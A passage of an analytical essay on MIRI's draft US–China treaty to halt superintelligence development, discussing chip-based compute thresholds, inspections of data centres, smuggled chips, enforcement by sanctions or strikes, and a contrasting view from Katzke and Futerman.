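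Inspectors can't detect a training run from its results until it is too late, so the draft would have them monitor the chips. Countries would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored sites, which must be few enough for inspectors to cover. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, and could pause a run that worried them. Either country could also request an inspection at short notice if it suspected cheating.

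A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of its top speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small group that stayed below the limit could make little progress. But the draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, the same cluster could match a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today in about seven months. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and into training across many distant sites, though MIRI admits that banning research is normally a bad idea.

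Monitoring only new chips would be easier, but the draft rejects it because a hidden stock of old ones could be enough for a secret project. China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Software updates that make chips report their activity remotely don't solve this, since an owner could refuse to install them.

Inspectors would do most of their work in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Chinese officials would need permission to enter data centres in Texas and Virginia, including some that are also used for sensitive American military work. American officials would need the same access in China, where they would also have to find smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these chips amount to 660,000 H100 equivalents, enough for about 41,000 clusters at the draft's limit.

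Inspectors would also have to enter data centres in other countries. Washington could give orders to the American companies that run many of them, but the host country would still have to let the inspectors in. Malaysia recently had to ask Washington which firms were importing Nvidia chips, so it couldn't give inspectors a complete list today. The United Arab Emirates could refuse to join and keep its campus closed to inspectors. A host government's authority over a building would therefore matter more for a halt than in most disputes over access to AI.

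### How good would inspections have to be?

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They think a superintelligence project would need data centres so large that satellites could spot them, and that countries could agree to monitor only those. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be a smaller problem for superintelligence if countries keep the largest training clusters apart from the computers their armed forces use.

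That was more plausible in December 2024. Companies now use the same kinds of chips, and sometimes the same sites, for training, serving ordinary customers and military work. Separating these uses would be possible but expensive. Katzke and Futerman also accept that distributed training or more efficient methods would make control harder, and developers have made progress on both.

Katzke and Futerman also disagree with MIRI about force. In a trust dilemma, a country that believes the others are holding back has no reason to cheat, so they expect little need for punishment. MIRI's draft treaty allows sanctions and, as a last resort, limited cyberattacks or military strikes on sites that are developing superintelligence, even in countries that never signed. A strike based on a mistaken accusation could kill people at a data centre that wasn't developing superintelligence. Good information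 about what is in each building would protect both those people and the treaty.

Inspections on this scale would also give governments new power over their own citizens. The draft concedes that a state could misuse systems for tracking chips and researchers. It argues that freedom would suffer more if a private company built superintelligence, which could leave between one and ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. It suggests limiting the inspectors' authority and being open about their work. China has no independent court that could enforce those limits against the party, so the earlier argument about institutions applies to a halt as well as to a race.

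Neither government was worried enough to agree to such a treaty in mid-2025, according to the draft. MIRI therefore proposes smaller steps first. Each country would track its own chips, warn the other before large training runs and help test inspection methods. The defence bill now before Congress would require tracking for advanced chips that American companies ship abroad. This would be a start, but most of the chips Chinese inspectors would want to count are in the United States.
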